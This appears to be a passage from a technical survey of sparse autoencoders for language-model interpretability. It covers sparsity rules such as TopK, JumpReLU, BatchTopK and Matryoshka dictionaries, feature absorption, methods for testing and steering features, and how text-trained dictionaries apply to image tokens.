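TopK also removes the cause of shrinkage, since its loss doesn't penalize higher strengths. Gao and colleagues checked this by keeping each autoencoder's directions and choice of active features fixed and refitting the strengths. Refitting raised the strengths on average in L1 autoencoders but not in TopK ones. It closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two, so TopK must also improve the directions or the choice of features.

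"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, and only 7% of the features were dead. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in some runs. One countermeasure was to start the encoder with the same weights as the decoder. The other was a small extra loss that trains the strongest dead features to reconstruct the error the live features leave. This gives dead features a gradient, so they can recover without resampling.

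Even this dictionary loses much of the information GPT-4 uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The dictionary preserves 98.2% of performance by a more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from setting the residual stream activations to zero. Setting them to zero does so much damage that even poor reconstructions score well.

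### Letting the number of active features vary

TopK uses *k* features for every token, whether the token is simple or complicated. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation and suggested constraining only the average number of features. Two other rules let the number vary from token to token.

JumpReLU, from Google DeepMind, gives each feature its own learned threshold. Suppose the encoder's reading for a feature is 3 when the feature is present and, because of interference from similar features, 0.6 when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU keeps both readings, including the false positive of 0.6. Subtracting 1 before applying the ReLU removes the false positive but also lowers the true reading to 2. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 sets 0.6 to zero and leaves 3 unchanged.

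Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train these autoencoders with a penalty of λ for each active feature, regardless of its strength. This avoids shrinkage, but the thresholds are hard to train. A tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect on a given input, so it gives the optimiser no gradient. Over many inputs, however, raising a threshold slightly switches off a few activations that were just above it. Switching off each one lowers the penalty by λ and usually makes the reconstruction slightly worse. The training method estimates the net effect on the loss from activations very close to the threshold and moves the threshold accordingly.

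With dictionaries of 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same L0, and often slightly better. Five people rated 405 features and found JumpReLU and TopK features about equally interpretable. Both methods produce some features that are active on more than 10% of tokens and tend to be harder to interpret, but these made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

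BatchTopK keeps TopK's direct control over sparsity but applies the limit to a whole training batch. With *k* = 2 and a batch of two tokens, it keeps the four largest strengths in the batch, whichever token they belong to:

| | Strengths before the cut | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Second token | 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 2, 0.5 | 2 |

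After training, a token's features should not depend on which other tokens are in the batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) therefore replaces the batch rule with one fixed threshold for all features, estimated from the smallest strengths kept in a number of batches. The autoencoder then works like JumpReLU with a shared threshold.

The number of active features varies widely under this rule, from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The marker at the start of a text, which carries little information, needs very few. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. It also did better than JumpReLU throughout on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma-2-2B, it gave better reconstructions than JumpReLU, but these damaged the model's predictions less only at the lowest setting, with 16 active features.

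### Feature absorption

All these rules still reward an autoencoder for using few features, and this can leave gaps in a feature that looks reliable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B that responds to words that start with S, but not to "short". A separate feature for "short" activates instead, and its direction includes a component of "starts with S". They call this "feature absorption" because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

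Chanin and colleagues tested whether the language model uses this component by prompting it for a word's first letter. Setting the "short" feature to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the right answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

Training favours absorption because it allows the same vector to be reconstructed with fewer active features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each present at strength 1 when the word is "short". Representing them separately requires two active features and gives an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Under TopK, using one feature instead of two leaves room for another active feature.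 The general "starts with S" feature then has to stay off for "short", or the reconstruction would contain that direction twice.

Absorption happens whenever one underlying feature appears only together with another. In a toy model with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all four when they appeared independently, but absorption occurred when one could appear only alongside another. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model dictionaries they tested, and changing the dictionary size or L0 was not enough to prevent it.

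Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary splitting. If a feature for words starting with L splits into one for capitals and one for lower case, the two together still cover all of those words. With absorption, the general feature activates on most of the words it should but unpredictably misses a few. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a feature to detect something like deceptive behaviour.

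### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption by training several nested dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues gave theirs 65,536 features. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, as do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the whole set. The loss sums the errors of all five reconstructions.

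Suppose the smallest dictionary, made up of the first 2,048 features, includes "starts with S" but not "short". Switching off "starts with S" on the word "short" would then worsen that dictionary's reconstruction, so training tends to keep the feature active. General features tend to end up in the small dictionaries, and specific features among those added to make the larger ones.

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features had a feature for female words, including the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the feature for female words no longer responded to it. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features had both a feature for "Lily" and a general feature for female words that still responded to the name.

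On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. This test covers only the first letters of words, so the rate for other concepts may differ. Reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of variance explained instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

### Which rules are in use

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven rules for enforcing sparsity on more than 200 autoencoders, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features. With fewer than 100 active features, BatchTopK gave the best reconstructions, followed by TopK and JumpReLU, and the L1 penalty gave the worst. At 100 to 500 active features, most of the newer rules performed about equally. Matryoshka autoencoders, which also used BatchTopK, reconstructed less well but scored best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. Larger dictionaries improved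 reconstruction under every rule but made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka autoencoders.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the suite and rejected two of the five tests that Matryoshka won. Both tests remove features and measure the effect on classifiers. In some settings, scores on both fell during training, so an untrained autoencoder would have beaten a trained one. The audit did not cover the absorption test, where Matryoshka's advantage is largest. Chanin also trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder three times each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. Small improvements reported from single training runs are therefore weak evidence for a new sparsity rule.

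BatchTopK is now common in new work on language models. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses it for every autoencoder, and Chanin's audit trained both plain and Matryoshka versions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka nesting does not guarantee the same useful features in every training run.

JumpReLU remains common partly because Google DeepMind used it for Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. Karvonen and colleagues tested Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to about a million features, and both the absorption study and the 2026 audit relied on the collection. OpenAI released its autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. It released only a viewer for its 16-million-feature GPT-4 dictionary, so outside researchers can look through examples of those features but cannot run the autoencoder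 on new text.

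## Testing what a language-model feature responds to and what it does

Training gives each feature a direction but no label. To interpret a feature, researchers usually start with the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what those passages have in common. They then have to test this guess, because the feature may also activate on unrelated text or miss much of the text that fits the guess, and the language model may not use the feature at all.

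### Why the strongest examples mislead

A pattern in the examples that most activate a feature is weak evidence of what the feature responds to, because people can find a pattern for almost any direction. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on more than 600,000 sentences from four collections of text and sorted them by how strongly they activated single neurons. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 had different patterns in different collections. Among questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with the dates of events, such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described characters taking out things like a business card or a walkie-talkie.

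Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held the strongest examples for some direction or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random selections. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, even though there is no reason to expect a random direction to mean anything. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, this happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours with a common theme. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the activation space, so a direction's theme changes with the collection.

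To find out what a feature responds to, it helps to use varied text and look at weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues note that many neurons seem to respond to one thing at their strongest activations but respond to several at weaker ones, so they examined their features at every level of activation. The examples that activate a unit most strongly also give no information about what the unit does. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a 2020 paper, warns that such examples encourage people to assume that a neuron is responsible for a neatly defined part of the network's task.

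### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues tested their Arabic-script feature for specificity and sensitivity. A feature is specific if Arabic script is present whenever the feature is active, and sensitive if the feature is active whenever Arabic script is present. Both tests need a separate detector of Arabic script. Theirs gives each string of text *s* a score:

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)} \;=\; \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

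The two forms are equal by Bayes's rule. Arabic script has its own blocks in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, so a program can easily recognise it. If a string contains only Arabic letters, P(Arabic | *s*) is 1. Dividing by a base rate of 0.13% gives about 770, and the score is the natural logarithm of that, 6.6. If the string contains any other character, even a full stop, the detector sets the probability to one in ten billion, and the score falls far below zero.

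Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, about 600 times its normal share. It makes up only 25% of the tokens on which the feature is barely active, and 98% of those on which its strength is above 5. The strong activations matter most because, in a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the predictions grows with its strength. The weak activations could still have a second meaning. Templeton and colleagues also saw features become less specific at low strengths in Claude 3 Sonnet. They suggest that weak activations may indicate related ideas or low confidence, or come from interference between overlapping directions.

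The feature also misses some Arabic text. It doesn't activate on the prefix "al-" ("the"), which a different Arabic feature responds to instead. When the tokenizer splits a character into two tokens, the feature activates only on the second, and a third feature activates on the first. Using this feature alone to detect Arabic would therefore miss tokens that other features in the dictionary represent.

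The feature's activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the detector's output across 40 million tokens. False alarms and misses both lower the correlation, so it reflects both specificity and sensitivity without separating them. The correlation also depends on the quality of the detector. The DNA feature has a correlation of 0.8 with its detector, and the feature was right in nearly all the disagreements that Bricken and colleagues examined. For example, the detector rejects a DNA sequence with a space in it. The main base64 feature has a correlation of only 0.38, mostly because its detector also accepts hexadecimal numbers, which have a separate feature in the dictionary.

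Bricken and colleagues chose these features because a simple program can recognise what they respond to, which makes them easy to check. No simple program can recognise text about fantasy games, or most of the subjects that features in a large model respond to. Templeton and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). It rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. All the strong activations fitted the descriptions well. The bridge feature also responded weakly to some other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

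### Text a feature should respond to

Sensitivity is harder to measure for such features because it requires a fair sample of text about the concept, including text on which the feature is inactive. Templeton and colleagues had no systematic way to do this. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language.

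In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) show a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and ask it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The method needs no written description of the feature, so a bad description cannot lower the score.

They applied it to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. So about one in sixteen features that looked clear from their examples was an unreliable detector. To check that the generated text was a fair test, annotators compared passages that did not activate a feature with passages that did. They rated 79% of the non-activating passages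 as indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, close to the 83% for real examples.

The true share of unreliable features could be higher or lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features they sampled from this dictionary. These features were either too rare or did not activate reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven kinds of autoencoder they compared. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs.

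### A human annotator's scores

To judge typical features instead of chosen ones, Bricken and colleagues had an annotator score random features and neurons without knowing which were which. They divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. The annotator first formed an interpretation from the examples and from the next tokens that the unit makes more likely, then scored it:

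| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the annotator in the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |
| Do the tokens with high activation fit it? | 0 to 5 |
| Do the tokens the unit makes more likely fit it? | 0 to 3 |
| If some of those tokens don't fit, are their effects clearly weaker than the others'? | 0 or 1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the fourth question applies only if the unit has lost points on the third. Across 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means the annotator could not form a hypothesis. The annotator considered units with scores above 8 quite interpretable.

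This is a large difference, and it does not depend on the strongest examples alone, because the examples came from the whole range of activation. But the only annotator, Adam Jermyn, was also an author of the paper and helped design the scoring rules. Hiding the labels reduces bias, though someone who has studied many features may still recognise them from the examples. The median also excludes 460 of the dictionary's 4,096 features, which were dead or almost never active. It measures whether a person can make sense of a feature, and a person can find a coherent explanation that is slightly wrong.

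### Scores from a language model

Scoring by hand is too slow for dictionaries with thousands or millions of features. Cunningham and colleagues used an automated method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. For each feature, it has five steps:

1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
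2. Find the 20 fragments with the strongest activations. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the activations marked, and ask it to describe what the feature responds to.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation on each token of five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This is the autointerpretability score.
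5. Skip the feature if fewer than 20 of the fragments activate it.

The first five features in one of their dictionaries, for layer 1 of Pythia-70M, give an idea of the results:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
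| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0.57 means that the predictions account for about a third of the variation in the true activations, while a correlation of 0.19 means they account for less than 4%. A meaningful feature can still score low, because GPT-4 may have missed the pattern or GPT-3.5 may have applied a good description badly.

The scores are more informative when compared across methods. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from each layer and 150 directions from each of four alternatives: individual neurons of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible, while ICA finds directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible. The autoencoder's features scored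 far higher than all four in the early layers. Their lead then shrank, until they were about level with ICA in layer 4 and barely ahead in the last layer. Neurons scored no better than random directions, as expected if single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning.

Two checks support the features' lead in the early layers. When the researchers scored the descriptions on random fragments only, all the scores fell but the features stayed ahead. The second check dealt with a difference in sparsity, since an autoencoder's feature activates only above a threshold, while a PCA or ICA direction is active on about half of all inputs. Limiting PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions per token as the autoencoder closed only a small part of the gap. ICA remained at a disadvantage because it was so slow that the researchers could run it on only about 4 million activation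 vectors.

It is unclear why the lead shrinks. Autoencoders may work less well in late layers, or the features there may be more complex. The protocol may also underrate late features, because they are often easier to understand by their effect on the next token than by their response to earlier ones, and GPT-4 was shown only what activated them. For example, one feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M activates inside parentheses, and the tokens it promotes most are all forms of the closing parenthesis.

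Bricken and colleagues ran an automated test of whether a feature's description predicts these effects. They gave Claude the description and asked whether particular tokens were likely to come next when the feature was active. Half of the tokens were ones the feature promotes, and half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude had written each description after seeing the ten tokens the feature promotes most, but the test left those ten out.

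Automated scores depend heavily on the text used in the test. A typical feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, so a random sample mostly rewards a description for predicting zero. A sample with many strong activations mostly tests whether the description fits the extreme cases. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted their test to match how often features really activate, many features scored close to zero. Features from a copy of their model with shuffled weights also had a higher median score than features from the original model, so high scores don't prove that a model has learned anything.

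In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue that a feature's description should above all distinguish text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. In their detection test, a language model reads the description and judges whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. A description that names a common word but not the context in which that word activates the feature can do well at fuzzing and badly at detection.

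Paulo and colleagues also found that the choice of examples affects the description. Descriptions based on only the strongest examples tended to be precise but too narrow, while those based on examples spread evenly over the range of activation could be too vague. Some features could not be described well from their inputs. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its description got a detection score of only 0.6. For such features, Paulo and colleagues propose describing how the model's output changes when someone turns the feature up.

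Describing a million features this way costs about $200, not counting the tests. Newer systems spend more on each feature. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), for instance, an AI agent proposes a description, repeatedly tests and refines it, then scores the result with measures that include detection and fuzzing.

### Removing a feature

These tests show what activates a feature, but not whether the model uses it. The autoencoder could have learned patterns in the text that the model doesn't use in later computation. A feature's effect on that computation is independent evidence, because the autoencoder is trained only on activation vectors.

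Ablation sets a feature to zero. Bricken and colleagues ran the model up to the MLP layer, subtracted the feature's direction times its strength from the activation vector **x**, giving **x** − fᵢ(**x**)**d**ᵢ, and ran the rest of the model. Subtracting from the original vector instead of the reconstruction keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the result. Without the Arabic-script feature, the model predicted Arabic text less well. The only predictions that improved were of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. When the researchers instead held the feature at its highest observed strength and gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, it continued in Arabic script.

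Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature in Pythia-70M that activates on apostrophes. This lowered the model's prediction of "s", which follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives, more than that of any other token. Other features activate on the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". The ablation therefore helped narrow the interpretation of the feature from apostrophes in general to apostrophes followed by "s".

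How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and looked for the features that made it prefer "sad" to "happy". By ablating (removing) features, they found one for wanting to be alone and another for sadness. Some of the most active features, such as one for "be" in "want to be", had less effect on the answer. Over this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of ablating it was only 0.12. Attribution, a faster way to estimate that effect, multiplies the feature's activation by the rate at which the output changes along the feature's direction. Its correlation with the measured effect was about 0.8, so researchers can use it to choose which features to ablate.

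A feature can be important even if ablating it has little effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites work on backup behaviour, in which later parts of a model that are normally dormant take over when an earlier part stops working. If this happens when a feature is ablated, the output may change little even though the model normally relies on that feature.

### Swapping features between two sentences

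Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether a behaviour depends on a small number of features. They used the indirect object task, in which a model completes a text such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The answer is "Bob". In a second version, Vanessa takes Bob's place and the answer is "Vanessa". They changed the activations for the Bob version, a few features at a time, until the model's predictions matched those for the Vanessa version.

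Let **x** be the activation vector for a token in the Bob sentence and **x̄** the vector at the same position in the Vanessa sentence. For a chosen set of features *F*, the edited vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' \;=\; \mathbf{x} + \sum_{i\in F}\big(f_i(\bar{\mathbf{x}})-f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Suppose one feature has strength 3 in the Bob sentence and 0 in the Vanessa sentence, and a second has strengths of 0 and 2.5. The edit subtracts 3 times the first feature's direction and adds 2.5 times the second's. This is called activation patching. The researchers applied it at every token in one layer, ran the rest of the model, and measured the KL divergence between its predictions and those for the Vanessa sentence. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. A search over 50 examples ordered the features so that each further patch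 usually brought the predictions closer to the target.

In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, patching features reached a given KL divergence with fewer patches and smaller changes to the activations than patching PCA directions. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity. This is evidence that the features divide up the information for this task more neatly than the PCA directions do.

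However, patching features could not match the target completely, because even if *F* includes the whole dictionary, the edited vector still contains the part of the Bob activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Sparser dictionaries reconstruct less, so patching with them ended further from the target. Patching every PCA direction would replace the whole vector and match the target exactly.

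The experiment covers one simple task, and PCA is an easy baseline to beat, since its directions must be at right angles and there cannot be more of them than the vector has dimensions. More generally, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed in two realistic cases that changing activations along arbitrary directions can give a misleading picture of how a model works. A patching result is more convincing when it agrees with other evidence, such as what activates the feature.

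### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Steering sets a feature to a chosen value while the model generates text. Templeton and colleagues split each activation vector into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. They changed one feature in the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and repeated this at every token. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest value in the training data made Claude 3 Sonnet identify itself as the bridge.

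They examined a feature for errors in code in more detail. It activated on a variable misspelt "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so a description such as "typos in code" would have been too narrow. Steering then changed how the model continued a short Python session:

| Code in the prompt | Strength of the feature, relative to its maximum | What the model produced |
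|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 times | An invented error message |
| Contains a bug | −5 times | The result the code would have given without the bug |
| Contains a bug, with an extra input prompt at the end | −5 times | The code rewritten without the bug |

The previous result depended on small details of the prompt. Another feature activates on functions that add numbers. Holding this feature at five times its maximum activation made the model treat a multiplication function as an addition function, so it output 3 instead of 2 for the inputs 1 and 2.

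These results are stronger evidence than a list of examples, because the researchers interpreted each feature from text that activates it and then predicted its effect on text that does not. But steering usually needed strengths that never occur naturally. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because related features normally activate together, whereas steering changes only one. At around 100 times the feature's natural maximum, the model typically broke down and repeated a single token. Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but ablation at normal strengths is better evidence that the model relies on that direction. The researchers also chose which successes to publish, so these examples can't be used to estimate how often steering works.

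### How much the dictionary leaves out

A dictionary could pass all these tests feature by feature and still miss most of what a layer does. The usual check is to replace the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} \;=\; \frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

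Each *L* is the model's average prediction loss when the layer's activations are set to zero, replaced by the reconstruction, or left unchanged. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than setting the activations to zero scores 0%. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with the 4,096-feature dictionary they studied most closely, and 94.5% with their largest, which had 131,072 features.

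They consider these figures overestimates, because a model with the layer removed is such a weak baseline. In informal experiments, training a model from scratch with a small MLP layer recovered similarly high percentages. Recovering the last few per cent may also require far more features than recovering the first few, if much of the remaining loss comes from a long list of rare features.

Reconstructions look worse when measured by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in Pythia-70M with their autoencoder's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. The loss therefore rose by ln(40/25), or 0.47, and the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token fell from 1 in 25 to 1 in 40. Their autoencoder wasn't necessarily worse than Anthropic's, which replaced only the MLP activations of a one-layer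 model. Much of the information in such a model bypasses the MLP layer through the residual stream, but when the residual stream itself is replaced, all the information has to pass through the reconstruction.

Features that nobody can interpret also improve the results on both measures. A stricter test would replace each feature's strength with the strength a language model predicts from the feature's description, and then measure the loss. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this in the simplest way for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens, at 2023 prices.

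Researchers can also check whether a dictionary has features for particular concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their dictionary of 34 million. Whether a concept has its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in text, which they tested with the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each of their three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when it appeared slightly less than once per *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. When a concept has no feature of its own, the reconstruction may still represent it with a combination of broader features, such as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State"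 for New York City.

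## Applying a dictionary learned from text to images

The simplest way to extend the method to images is to show the language model pictures and apply a dictionary trained on text to its activations. Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, which accepts images as well as text. Their dictionaries were trained only on text, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature also activated on pictures of the bridge.

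Features for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure also activated on pictures of those subjects. Two features related to computer security gave more surprising results. One that activates on insecure code also activated on images of people bypassing security measures. The other, which activates on text about backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system), also activated on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for devices that record keystrokes, and jewellery with a USB drive inside. These objects don't look alike, so the feature seems to respond to the idea of secret access.

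Some features activate strongly on many pictures regardless of what they show. To find the features relevant to a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The strongest remaining feature was the one for the bridge. The next two respond to text about San Francisco, and the fourth responds to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

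These are selected examples, and the ratings of how well each feature matched its description covered only text. The work therefore doesn't show how many text-trained features respond correctly to pictures, or how often they respond to the wrong ones. Templeton and colleagues called the observation very preliminary, but saw it as a reason for optimism because a dictionary used to check a model's safety would have to work on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

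### How a picture reaches the dictionary

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes how many open models process pictures. A separate network, the image encoder, cuts the picture into small squares called patches and computes a vector for each. A projector, often just one matrix, converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, enter the residual stream alongside the text tokens and pass through the same layers.

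An image token is a vector with the same number of dimensions as a text token, so the dictionary can decompose it without any changes. The language model may also use the same directions for both, because it has to write about the picture and its later layers can already turn a direction for bridges into words about bridges.

None of this shows that the image encoder is organised like the language model. Suppose the encoder represents bridges along (1, 0) and dogs along (0, 1), while the language model uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). A projector that rotates the plane converts the encoder's directions into the language model's. The text dictionary would then work perfectly on image tokens, although none of its directions match the encoder's. The encoder might not even have a direction for bridges, since the language model's layers could compute one from simpler visual information.

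The same concept can have different directions in images and text, even in models trained to align the two. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) looked for pairs of image and text features that activate together in CLIP and similar models. The cosine distance between the image and text directions was 0.42 for baseball and 0.50 for policemen, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle.

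*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that standard autoencoders trained on both image and text vectors learned mostly separate features for each. An autoencoder that selects its features one after another found more features that responded to both, so part of the separation comes from the choice of autoencoder.

### Where image tokens start to share features with text

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) looked for the depth at which a text dictionary begins to fit image tokens. They connected CLIP's image encoder to the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and trained only the projector between them. Because the language model stayed the same, it could not develop new directions for images, and the existing Gemma Scope dictionaries remained valid.

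The early layers' dictionaries reconstructed the image tokens poorly and used many features. Reconstruction quality and the number of features used approached their values for text at about layer 18 of 26.

For a third measure, Venhoff and colleagues tested whether the features fit the content of the picture. They removed features that activate on a large share of images or text, then took the three strongest remaining features across all of a picture's tokens. They asked GPT-4o whether any of the three descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. The share of pictures with a match also rose steeply in the middle-to-late layers. Because one match per picture is enough, a high share doesn't mean that most image tokens have a clear interpretation.

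Other models show a similar trend. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained new dictionaries on a mixture of text and image tokens from LLaVA-Next, an open model. In deeper layers, human raters found more features with the same meaning in text and images. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B using transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate what an MLP layer computes. Features that combine visual and semantic content appeared only in the higher layers. Features for similar-looking things also tended to activate together, which suggests that the language model keeps a partly separate visual space.

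Some apparent evidence that text and images share features is weaker because the image tests also involved text. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) asked LLaVA to define a concept, such as a clock, and to describe a picture of one. Similar features were active in both cases, but the researchers recorded the features for the picture while LLaVA was writing its description, so similar wording could explain the overlap. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) used a dictionary learned from text to classify images with Google's PaliGemma 2. The results were promising but preliminary, and the model received text along with each image.

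Features shared only in late layers may also have little effect on the answer. When Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero after layer 12 of LLaVA-Next, its descriptions remained coherent. They concluded that the model had already moved the image information into the text tokens. A coherent description can still be wrong, but steering image tokens also worked better in early layers, which is consistent with their conclusion. Directions calculated from images could make the model describe a different object, whereas directions calculated from words did no better than random ones.

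Krojer and colleagues challenge the idea that early image tokens have no counterpart in language. They compared each image token with stored vectors for words in about three million captions, rather than with a dictionary of features. The vectors came from several layers of the language model. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five closest words described the patch, something related to it or something elsewhere in the picture. Across 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of image tokens met one of these criteria. The figures were 32% and 24% for two older methods, which compare tokens with the model's fixed input or output vocabulary.

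Image tokens in the first few layers were closest to text tokens from the middle of the model, around layers 8 to 16. This could explain much of the poor fit that Venhoff and colleagues found. Each Gemma Scope dictionary is trained on one layer, so they compared early image tokens with features of early text, when features from a middle layer might have fitted better. Applying a middle-layer dictionary to early image tokens would test this.

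### Training the projector to fit the dictionary

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, made image tokens fit the text dictionaries from the start. Their method, VISTA, also trains only the projector, but adds a second term to its loss:

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(\mathbf{x}_l)-\mathbf{x}_l\rVert^2$$

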